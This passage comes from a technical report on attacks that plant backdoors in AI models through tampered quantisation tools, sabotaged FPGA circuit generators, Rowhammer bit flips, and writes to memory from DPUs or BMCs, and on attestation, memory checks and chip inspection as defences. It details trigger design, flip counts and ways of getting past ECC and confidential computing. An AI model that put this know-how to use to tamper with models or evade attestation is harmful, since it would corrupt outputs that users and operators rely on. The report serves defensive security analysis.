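QVec did best at 8 bits, but no method was reliably best at 4 bits. QVec's results may be somewhat optimistic. The paper says the method needs no triggered samples, yet its printed algorithm chooses the α with the lowest attack success rate, which a defender can't measure without the trigger.

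In language models, quantisation can activate bad behaviour without any trigger in the prompt. One attacked model, Gemma-2B, inserted a chosen keyword into 0.07% of its answers at full precision and 92.9% after 8-bit quantisation. QVec brought the rate back to 0.07%. In one 4-bit format, QVec also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 38.9 to 31.9.

All of these defences assume that nobody has tampered with the quantisation tool. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates QURA, an attack in which a tampered tool plants a backdoor in a clean model solely by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. The tool uses the small set of sample images that customers normally supply for quantisation, so the attacker needs no training data.

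At 4 bits, QURA succeeded between 78.48% and 100% of the time on nine combinations of image model and dataset, and reduced accuracy by at most 1.87 points compared with ordinary quantisation. It was less reliable at 8 bits, where the steps are smaller and rounding has less effect. On one ResNet-18 model it succeeded only 35.10% of the time. On another it reached 95.25%, but accuracy fell from 53.40% to 20.48%, which any customer would notice. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, it succeeded more than 98% of the time at both precisions.

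Since QURA moves each weight by less than one step, a search for large changes between the original and quantised files would find nothing. Quantising the original again with a trusted copy of the same tool and the same sample images and settings should reveal the different roundings, if the tool produces the same output each time. A different tool is less useful for this comparison because some honest tools also choose how to round each weight, to preserve accuracy. Still, a customer who has a clean original can use the trusted tool's output instead.

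Another option is to scan the quantised model, which would at least examine the weights that the chip receives. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences on image classifiers with an ordinary BadNets backdoor. Detection fell from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Detection was already low at full precision, and the study covered only one type of attack and two datasets, so it doesn't show that quantised models can't be scanned. Neural Cleanse still worked on traffic signs in a 4-bit simulation that kept floating-point arithmetic. Its failure at 8 bits may therefore be due more to missing gradients than to lower precision.

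### Sabotage added by a circuit generator

The attacker in *FINN-Tro* controls part of the FINN tool and uses it to insert the counter-based circuits. The paper tests six versions on a PYNQ-Z1 FPGA board, with one network trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and sets the counter's limit to five predictions.

| Change to the final scores | When it happens | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
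|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise class 3 | Every fifth prediction | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise class 3 | From the fifth prediction onwards | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | Every fifth prediction | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | From the fifth prediction onwards | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower class 3 | Every fifth prediction | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower class 3 | From the fifth prediction onwards | 84.33% | 78.84% |

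Speed and power barely changed in any version.

FINN checks the circuit it generates by simulating it and comparing the result with a reference. The check uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. A circuit can therefore pass the check and still fail almost immediately in normal use.

A count triggers this sabotage and the content of the image plays no part, so it is not a backdoor. The researchers leave circuits that respond to chosen inputs to future work.

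A stateful test, which runs many images without resetting the circuit, would expose the severe versions quickly. When the circuit permanently raises class 3, every label from the fifth image onwards is the same, so a dozen varied images would reveal the fault. Detecting the mildest version requires comparing the circuit's labels with those of the quantised model in software. This version turns at least 0.9% of labels from right to wrong, so a run of 500 random images would miss it only about 1% of the time.

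Real attackers would choose a higher limit. The MNIST circuit processes about 737,000 images a second, so a million predictions would take it under two seconds. The CIFAR-10 circuit processes about 2,000 a second, so it would take 25 days to reach the limit of a 32-bit counter, about 4.3 billion predictions, and each further bit would double that time. Testers should also vary the length of their runs, because an attacker who knows the usual length can set the counter just above it. Even a very long run of ordinary images would not reveal a circuit that activates only on a particular trigger. Translation validation could find both kinds of circuit before they activate, but it would have to cover the generated hardware description as well as the network's graph, and the customer would still have to trust the software that turns this description into a bitstream.

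## Weights altered in memory after deployment, and what attestation prevents

An attacker who changes a model's weights in memory can make it give the answers they want, even if the chip is genuine and the model was clean and honestly compiled. A deployed model may stay in memory for months, and the arithmetic circuits multiply by whatever weights are stored there. Like the stop-sign chip, the machine then computes with changed weights, f(w + e, x), even though its circuits are unaltered.

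Unprivileged software can sometimes flip bits in another program's memory, and a privileged device inside the server can overwrite them.

### How repeated access flips bits

DRAM, the main memory of most computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4. Opening a row also drains a little charge from the rows next to it. If a program opens the same rows many thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge for its bit to change. This effect is called Rowhammer. The attacker's program never writes to the victim's data, so ordinary memory permissions don't prevent these changes.

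Memory makers responded by adding circuits that detect frequently opened rows and refresh the neighbouring rows early. These circuits can track only a few rows at a time, and researchers have repeatedly overwhelmed them by mixing in decoy accesses.

The cells that flip differ from one memory module to the next, even among modules of the same model. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three DDR4 modules and found vulnerable cells in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of their pages (blocks of 4 kilobytes). Brief hammering gave erratic results, but after 500 refresh cycles the same cells flipped each time. An attacker can therefore map a module's weak cells in advance.

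### What one flipped bit does to a weight

In the 32-bit floating-point format described earlier, let s be the sign bit, E the exponent and m the fraction between 0 and 1 that the remaining bits, called the mantissa, represent. The number's value is

v = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + m)

For the weight 0.75, s is 0, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and m is 0.5, so v = 2^(−1) × 1.5. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses this weight to show how much the effect of a flip depends on which bit flips.

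| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Second-highest mantissa bit | 0.875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 2.55 × 10^38 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.75 raises its stored exponent, E, from 126 to 254, which multiplies the weight by 2^128. In the 16-bit format that many GPUs use, the exponent has only five bits, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^16, turning 0.75 into 49,152.

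Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage a single bit flip can do. In the earlier quantisation example, the integer 25 stood for a weight of 0.100. Its highest bit counts for −128, so flipping that bit gives −103, or a weight of −0.412, which is the largest change a single flip can make.

An enormous weight usually ruins the model's accuracy because it outweighs the other numbers for almost every image, and an operator would soon notice. A backdoor requires a change that has almost no effect until the trigger appears.

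### Bit-flip backdoors, from 84 flips to one

Rakin, He and Fan published the Targeted Bit Trojan in 2020. It adds a backdoor to a quantised model already in use by flipping selected bits of its weights. Roy and colleagues report that it needs 84 flips for a small image classifier, and that ProFlip, a successor from 2021, needs 12. Both attacks were software simulations in which the attacker could flip any bit.

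In real memory, only about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, according to a figure that Roy and colleagues cite. If a model's bits were placed at random, the chance of 12 chosen bits all landing on vulnerable cells would be about one in 4 × 10^39. Attackers can improve these odds by influencing where a model's pages go, but they can't rearrange the bits within a page.

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, describe their attack as the first to carry out the whole process on real hardware. They designed the backdoor to need at most one bit flip per memory page.

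OneFlip, an attack by Li, Meng and colleagues, needs to flip only one bit in a model that uses 32-bit numbers. The attacker first chooses a bit of a weight in the final layer, then designs a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight. Earlier attackers usually chose the trigger first and then looked for bits to flip. In the paper's example, the flip changes the weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On ordinary images the neuron outputs about 0.1, so its contribution to the attacker's class rises only from 0.075 to 0.15. With the trigger, the neuron outputs 10 and contributes 15.

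Across four image datasets, OneFlip's average attack success rate was 99.6%, and average accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06%. The attacker needs a copy of the weights, a few clean images and a program running on the same machine as the model. The demonstrations used a 16-gigabyte Samsung DDR3 module and an 8-gigabyte Hynix DDR4 module, according to the news report *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip*. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) introduces SOLEFLIP, a one-flip attack on quantised models with an average success rate of 98.9%.

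These averages assume that only the chosen bit flips, but hammering a page often flips other vulnerable cells too. When Roy and colleagues repeated OneFlip on their three memory modules, it worked well for a ResNet-20 model on the least vulnerable module. On the most vulnerable, its success rate was 66.7% and the model's clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2%. With VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. Roy and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used their own hammering settings, so a gentler OneFlip attack might do less damage, but their results show that a bit-flip backdoor can fail visibly on real memory.

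ROBBIN accounts for the unwanted flips when designing the backdoor. Its attacker maps the memory module's weak cells, calculates what all the flips in a page would do to each part of the model, and places parts of the model in the pages whose flips help the backdoor most. For 8-bit models, the attack took 70 to 434 flips in 13 to 48 pages. The success rate was close to 90% or higher on all three modules, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%.

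The bit flips account for only part of that success rate. In a test of a defence, Roy and colleagues kept ResNet-20's weights off all vulnerable pages of one memory module, so that hammering could not change them. The trigger, a learned patch of 10 by 10 pixels on a 32-by-32 image, still produced the attacker's label 62% of the time on the unmodified 8-bit model and 49% on the 32-bit one. With the flips, the rates were 95% and 90%. The flips also reduced accuracy on clean images by 5 to 6 percentage points, which an operator could detect by measuring the running model's accuracy.

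The attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the model, although *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, studies a version of the attack for "grey-box" models, which the attacker knows only in part.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

All of these backdoors were in the memory of ordinary processors. Large models usually run from a GPU's own memory, which refreshes more often and responds more slowly, so an attacker can hammer it fewer times between refreshes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to flip bits in a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attacker could run ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim, and error correction was off. The attack caused eight bit flips in the four memory banks tested.

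A single flip in the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%. The Hacker News (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% in one case. The researchers reduced accuracy but did not build a trigger or make the model choose a particular wrong answer.

Several attacks in 2026 instead use the flips to take over the computer by corrupting page tables, the records that determine which physical memory each program can reach. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two independent teams gained full control of the host's memory from a GPU. This required the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings. The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts of memory an attached device can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a similar attack that can succeed even with the IOMMU on.

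An attacker who controls the host can write any weights, so the number of bit flips a backdoor needs no longer matters. The published GPU experiments demonstrate taking over the host, and planting a backdoor would be a further step.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer.

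| Attack | Where it was shown | Attacker's access | Flips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan (2020) | Simulation | Copy of the weights, some clean images | 84 | Backdoor |
| OneFlip (2025) | DDR3 and DDR4 modules | The same, plus a program on the victim's machine | 1 | Backdoor |
| GPUHammer (2025) | Nvidia A6000, error correction off | A program on a shared GPU | 1 | Accuracy damage |
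| ROBBIN (2026) | Three DDR4 modules | Copy of the weights, a program on the victim's machine, a map of weak cells | 70–434 for 8-bit models | Backdoor, with some loss of accuracy |
| GPUThor (2026) | Nvidia A6000, error correction on | An ordinary program on the GPU | 2 or 3 within 16 bytes | Crash, or control of the host |

It is unclear how many other GPUs are vulnerable. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, a type of memory used in data centres. But according to *GPUBreach*, a security notice from Nvidia suggests that several generations may be affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell chips that many AI companies use.

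### Writing to memory through a privileged device

Servers contain small auxiliary computers with extensive control over the main one. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff manage a server remotely. NVIDIA warns that a BMC can change start-up settings and install firmware, often outside the reach of security monitoring, and that a compromised BMC can be difficult or impossible to detect. A data processing unit (DPU) handles networking and encryption for the server and can access its memory directly.

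Eclypsium's attack on a chatbot's weights, made public in October 2026, went through these devices. Scripps News, which carried CNN's account of the work, gives two examples. One altered model greatly raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

The attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings, which the news account doesn't name, must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The attack takes less than a minute. Eclypsium considers states such as China, Russia and the US capable of it. *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, a separate talk by Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov, describes how to bypass secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and then attack the host's memory from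 there.

Nvidia told CNN that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry. Nvidia also says that memory access controls can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well these controls work depends on how operators configure them, and said it was working with Nvidia on this. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the findings, called the attack fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results.

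The two examples show that an intruder can change what a model says about a chosen subject. They don't show how well the model still answered other questions, which would determine how long the change could go unnoticed.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's workstation GPUs keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in the group flips, the memory system corrects it. If two flip, it detects the error but can't repair it. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit. When that happens, the "correction" changes a fourth bit and the program continues with bad data.

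ECC would stop OneFlip, because the GPU would correct the single flipped bit whenever it read the weight. To change a weight silently, an attacker would need three flips in the same 16 bytes, which hold only four 32-bit weights. ECC's attempted correction would then flip a fourth bit, and all four flips would have to suit the backdoor. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues found one triple error and 94 double errors in four banks of an A6000. Building a precise backdoor from triple errors therefore looks very difficult.

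They used the errors to attack page tables instead. After a double error, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down, which is long enough to use the corrupted data. The researchers gained full control of the host this way when the IOMMU was off. The triple error causes no crash, and with it they succeeded even when the IOMMU was on. Finding usable errors took four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

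Nvidia had recommended ECC as the main defence against GPU Rowhammer. After receiving the new results in April 2026, it asked for an embargo until 25 August, when it planned to release a security notice. Turning ECC on is still worthwhile because it blocks the earlier attacks and makes the new one much slower. ECC uses about 6% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers supplied A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default.

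The GPU also counts the errors that ECC corrects, and a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

ECC does not protect against a DPU that overwrites weights. The memory system calculates new check bits for any data written through the normal route, so the altered weights pass the ECC check.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

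An operator can detect many changes by hashing the weights in memory when the model loads and again at intervals. If any bit has changed since loading, the later hash will differ from the first. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights occupies 16 gigabytes, which a GPU that reads 800 gigabytes a second can read in 0.02 seconds. Calculating a cryptographic hash takes longer, but a check every few minutes should be practical for many services.

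The check must cover the copy of the weights in memory. Roy and colleagues point out that an auditor who reloads the model from disk gets a clean copy and destroys the evidence of tampering. Reloading on a schedule does remove the backdoor until the attacker hammers the memory again.

Checking for weights outside the normal range takes less computation. This test would catch a weight of 2.55 × 10^38 but could easily miss a change from 0.75 to 1.5.

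Periodic hashing can miss changes that are reversed between checks. Rowhammer flips normally stay in place until someone rewrites the data, so the next check should find them. But an intruder with direct access to memory could change the weights, wait for one important query and restore the original weights before the next check. An intruder who controls the host could also make the checking program report the expected hash. The program and the reference hash therefore need protection from the host.

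Attackers can also target the code that runs the model. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack that flips one bit in this code. The attack damages accuracy and does not plant a backdoor, but it evaded all known defences because they examine the model. A hash of the weights would still match, so operators need to hash the code too.

The operator can also keep the model off weak memory. Roy and colleagues' defence did this and restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91%. The operator must first find the weak pages, and avoiding all of them would have left between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory on the three modules unused.

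### Memory encryption

Some server processors encrypt the memory of each virtual machine with a key that never leaves the chip. The usual cipher, AES, works on blocks of 16 bytes. If an attacker flips one encrypted bit, decryption turns the whole block into what looks like random data. A block can hold four 32-bit weights, and all four would become random numbers, each with an even chance of having an absolute value of 2 or more. The attacker can still damage the model this way but can no longer set a weight to a chosen value.

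Encryption alone doesn't detect changes to memory, and it doesn't stop someone from copying an old encrypted block back to the same address, where it will decrypt correctly. Processors therefore add access controls. AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the processor checks it to stop the host from changing those pages.

The H100, Nvidia's first GPU with a confidential mode, encrypts the data that travels between the CPU and the GPU. It leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted because that memory sits in the same package as the chip and is hard to tap. Circuits in the GPU block outside access to protected memory.

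### One attestation exchange

These protections help only if they are on, and a customer who rents a server can't see its settings. Attestation gives the customer signed evidence of those settings. For example, a hospital might want to run a private model on a rented H100, inside a confidential virtual machine that the host's software shouldn't be able to read or change.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives the GPU a private signing key, which stays inside the chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
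2. When the GPU starts, it calculates hashes of its firmware and records them with its security settings. Engineers call these records measurements.
3. The hospital's software in the virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the GPU and sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and the measurements, signed with its private key.
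5. A verifier that the hospital trusts checks the signature, traces the certificate back to Nvidia and confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked it. The nonce shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia publishes for approved firmware, and checks that the confidential mode is on.
7. The main processor provides a similar report about itself and the software in the virtual machine. If both reports pass, the hospital releases the key that decrypts its model.

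The hospital now has good evidence that Nvidia certified the GPU and that the GPU is running approved firmware with its protections on. A DPU or BMC should then be unable to write to the protected memory, which would block the route Eclypsium used.

The GPU's report doesn't include the model's weights. The hospital can cover them by having the measured software in the virtual machine check the model's hash as it loads. The hash shows only that the file is the expected one, so a backdoor already in the file would pass the check. The measurements also describe the machine at start-up, so they wouldn't reveal a bit that flipped an hour later.

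Attestation can't show that the circuit matches its design, because the signature comes from the chip being checked. If a foundry had added a weight-replacing trojan to this GPU, Nvidia would still have certified the chip, the firmware would still have the right hashes, and all seven steps would succeed.

### Attacks with access to the server

The hospital also depends on the signing keys staying secret. In 2025, three attacks undermined attestation by connecting equipment to a server's memory. They rely on the processors always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way, which reveals patterns and lets an attacker replay old blocks.

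An earlier attack, which Wilke describes in a dissertation, made two addresses refer to the same memory and forged attestation reports on SEV-SNP. Intel's equivalents, SGX and TDX, check for such duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, gets past that check with a circuit board that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. The board behaves normally during start-up and later redirects reads and writes. The researchers used it to read and change protected memory on SGX and to defeat attestation on SEV-SNP.

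WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an SGX machine's attestation key by recording the encrypted traffic between its Intel processor and DDR4 memory. Anyone holding that key could sign false attestation reports on any computer. TEE.fail applied the same idea to DDR5 memory, TDX and SEV-SNP with equipment costing less than $1,000. The keys it recovered could also be used to pass off unprotected AI work on Nvidia GPUs as protected by confidential computing.

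Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind fall outside the protection they promise, and AMD said it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail. That may be acceptable to customers who mainly fear remote intruders, but those who distrust the data centre's operator are still at risk, because its staff can open the server.

### The AMD flaws

In *FABRICKED* (2026), Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich broke SEV-SNP without physical access to the hardware. A security co-processor in AMD's chips sets up SEV-SNP's protections at start-up. The researchers changed how the chip's internal network routes data, so that the co-processor wrongly treated the set-up as complete. A malicious cloud operator could then read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections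 with 'Fabricked'* dates the disclosure to April 2026, and The New Indian Express reports that AMD has since issued patches.

A flaw in the main processor matters even if the GPU is sound. In the hospital's case, the virtual machine holds the decrypted weights before sending them to the GPU. An operator who can write to the virtual machine's memory could add a backdoor at that point, and the GPU's report would still be genuine.

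Fabricked is one of several such attacks. In October 2025 another ETH Zurich attack, *RMPocalypse*, exploited a brief gap in the protection of the page-ownership table during start-up. By overwriting eight bytes, an attacker could compromise the whole table and forge attestation. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) then showed that SEV-SNP can't guarantee correct execution when simultaneous multithreading is on, so that two programs can share a processor core. AMD rated StackWarp as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025.

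The Hacker News (2026) reports three more attacks from the summer and autumn of 2026. Two of them, Mior and Skyfall, target AMD servers. Both require control of the software that manages the virtual machines, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, so the likely attacker is again the cloud operator. AMD lists fixes dated 12 August but plans to give server makers the firmware they need in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The third attack, DDRop, reported in September, breaks both SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

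Customers can refuse to release a model's key to a machine with older firmware, which protects them against flaws that AMD has fixed. AMD derives each processor's signing key partly from its firmware version, so a machine running an old version can't normally sign a report as a newer one. The customer has to raise the minimum version after every fix, and wait if a server maker hasn't yet supplied the update.

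## Inspecting and testing the chip

Attestation can't reveal a trojan in the circuit itself, so someone has to examine the chip or its design. Engineers can verify the design before manufacture, run the finished chip on test inputs, measure its power use and speed, or photograph its layers.

### Verifying the design

Formal verification tries to prove that a circuit, as its code or netlist describes it, obeys a stated rule for every possible input. A useful rule for an accelerator would be that the loading circuit writes data to the on-chip memory exactly as it received them from the host. A program called a model checker searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. The stop-sign trojan breaks this rule whenever it swaps a weight, so a complete search would find the violation, however rarely the swap happened.

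Such searches are often incomplete because a circuit with n flip-flops can have up to 2^n states. The accelerator in the stop-sign experiment had 90,309 flip-flops. Engineers therefore often use bounded model checking, which covers only a limited number of clock cycles. A check of 100 cycles would miss a counter that activates after 5,000 cycles.

The engineer also has to choose the right rules. A rule about loading weights does not cover HAMLOCK's circuit, which changes the final scores. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) notes that formal verification can replace a clean reference only if the specification captures all allowed behaviour, which is feasible only for restricted classes of design.

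AI assistants can do some of this work. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used one to examine the encryption circuit described earlier, in which a sequence of three bytes triggers a trojan that leaks the key. The assistant found seven flip-flops that the circuit didn't need for encryption. It then wrote a simulation that triggered the leak, and a rule for a bounded model check, which reported a violation.

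This was much easier than a real search. As Help Net Security points out, the researchers had planted the trojan themselves. Two of the suspicious registers were called "trig_cnt" and "trojan_armed", names that a real attacker would avoid. The rule also referred to the exact trigger sequence, which the assistant had presumably read in the code. The model checker reported the violation at its first step, although the trigger takes three bytes to arrive. The check therefore probably started from a state in which the trojan was already armed. Seven extra flip-flops are also easy to notice in a small encryption circuit, but not among 90,309.

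In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried an automated workflow on an actual AI accelerator, the open-source NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator. They examined the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to other parts of the accelerator. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request had an unused address. The researchers were looking for missing access control, not trojans, and they stress that the rest of a finished chip might block unauthorised requests. If it doesn't, the weakness might help an attacker reach a dormant trojan after delivery.

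Popryho and colleagues look for trojans without a specification. Their software rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inversions. For example, "a or b" becomes "not (not a and not b)". The software then learns which patterns of connections are common in this uniform version of the design and ranks gates by how unusual their surroundings are. An engineer inspects the highest-ranked gates.

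The researchers tested the method on designs with up to 9.87 million nodes and report that it was the only one in their comparison to work reliably on all the multi-million-node designs. Inspecting the top-ranked 1% of nodes in the largest design would still mean checking 98,700 nodes, and modern chips can contain billions of gates. A trojan that closely resembled ordinary circuitry could also rank low, although the researchers think one would be impractical to build.

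All of these methods require the code or the netlist, which the buyer of a finished chip rarely has. They also can't detect changes that a foundry makes later.

### Running test inputs

Logic testing needs only the finished chip and a set of inputs with known correct outputs. Suppose a trojan activates when k signals take one exact combination of values. If every combination is equally likely in each test and the tests are independent, the probability of activating the trojan at least once in n tests is

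P = 1 − (1 − 2^(−k))^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n/2^k)

For a billion tests and a 32-bit trigger, n/2^k is about 0.233, which gives about a 21% chance of finding the trigger. For a 64-bit trigger, the same number of tests gives a chance of about 5 in 100 billion. About 20 billion tests would find the 32-bit trigger with 99% probability. At a billion tests a second, an even chance of finding the 64-bit trigger would take about 400 years.

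The trigger in Saha and colleagues' encryption circuit has only 24 bits, so a billion random bytes should activate it about 60 times. A chip that processes 100 million bytes a second would finish this test in ten seconds. But the trojan leaks the key through a status light, so a tester who checks only the encryption circuit's normal output could miss the leak.

The formula's assumptions rarely hold inside an accelerator. Random images make some values of a neuron's output more likely than others, so a tester can't work out how many images to try from the number of bits that HAMLOCK's circuit reads. The tests also aren't independent if the trojan counts past predictions, as in *FINN-Tro*.

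Testers can improve their chances by finding signals that rarely change and choosing inputs that activate several of them together. If four independent signals are each active in one test in 1,000, all four will be active in only about one in a trillion random tests, but a chosen input might activate them all. Popryho and colleagues cite several such methods, including some based on reinforcement learning, but add that these methods need substantial computation to cover large designs.

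### Measuring power and delay

Even a dormant trojan usually draws a little power and slows the signals on any wire it is attached to. An engineer may be able to detect it without knowing the trigger, by comparing the chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or delays with those of a clean chip.

The difference in power can be very small. The trojans in *FINN-Tro* changed on-chip power by no more than 9 milliwatts, or about half a percent of the 1.642 watts used by the smaller clean design and the 2.085 watts used by the larger one. HAMLOCK's share of power ranged from 0.01% to 3.39%, depending on the accelerator.

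Ordinary manufacturing differences can hide a change of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the power use of clean chips has a standard deviation of 2% and a trojan adds 0.5%. Measuring the same chip repeatedly reduces measurement error but not the variation between chips. The engineer would need 288 suspect chips and 288 clean ones for the difference between their averages to reach three standard errors.

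Comparing parts of the same chip could remove some of this variation. An accelerator contains many identical arithmetic units, so a unit with a trojan attached might stand out from the others. The comparison would be less useful for a trojan in the loading circuit or the final stage if the chip has only one of each.

### Finding a clean reference

These measurements need a golden reference, a chip or design known to be free of trojans. Testers can measure several chips, take them apart to check that they match the design, and use the recorded measurements as the reference. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) raises the basic problem of how to obtain the reference chip.

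If a foundry adds a trojan, the chip can be compared with the original design file, which doesn't contain the trojan. If the designer or the supplier of a licensed circuit block adds it, the trojan is in both the design file and every chip, so a comparison would find no difference. In HAMLOCK, the manufacturer controls the design, so the customer would have no independent reference for the circuit. Running the model in software gives a reference for the chip's predictions, but not for its layout or power use.

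### Photographing the layers

Imaging can reveal a trojan that never activates during tests. A chip consists mainly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits for functions such as AND. An attacker can replace one cell with another or put a working cell where the design has only filler. A laboratory can look for such changes by comparing images of the chip with the design file.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips with different process sizes, which roughly describe how small a chip's features are. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the chips had already been manufactured, so a "red team" created mismatches by altering the design files. For each chip, four of the mismatches imitated an added cell and six imitated a replaced cell. Without knowing where the changes were, a "blue team" removed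 silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope. Software then compared the images with the altered files.

| Process size | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
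| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers hoped that a better microscope, improved software and a clean room would help, since a single hair can cover a whole row of cells at that size.

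*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) re-examined the same images and found that better equipment would solve only part of the problem. Its method compares the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots in the images. Two cells with 16 vias between them, 12 of which match, get a similarity score of 0.75. The average score for pairs of cells with different functions was 0.50 at 28 nanometres and between 0.35 and 0.37 at the larger sizes. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical via patterns. Most of these pairs consisted of an inverter, which reverses a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

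The new method found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment. It produced fewer false alarms about replaced cells than the earlier software at 90 and 28 nanometres, but more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

But the red team made its changes at random positions, and a real attacker could choose cells that look alike. The researchers designed a 28-nanometre processor in which swapping two such cells gives every program the highest level of access. They did not manufacture the processor. The trojan also has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried to use a forbidden function. A trojan with a trigger would need many more swaps.

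Designers can prevent this attack with little effect on the chip's area or timing. When the researchers excluded the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from the 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013% and its timing worsened by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a large AI chip. The images of the 28-nanometre chip covered 0.962 square millimetres, while the H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an area that size, and the H100's much smaller features would require more detailed images. Several microscopes, or faster ones, could shorten the time.

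Imaging at this resolution also destroys the chip, so the customer can only inspect samples. One sample may be enough if a foundry altered the masks, because every chip made from them contains the trojan. If someone replaced 1% of a shipment with altered chips, ten random samples would include an altered one less than 10% of the time. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but at this level of detail it has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact but shows less detail.

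### Trojans in the dopants

Some changes don't alter the shape of any cell. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that using the wrong type of dopant in parts of a logic gate can fix its output at 1. This change takes up no extra space and doesn't alter the metal or any other shape that ordinary imaging can reliably show.

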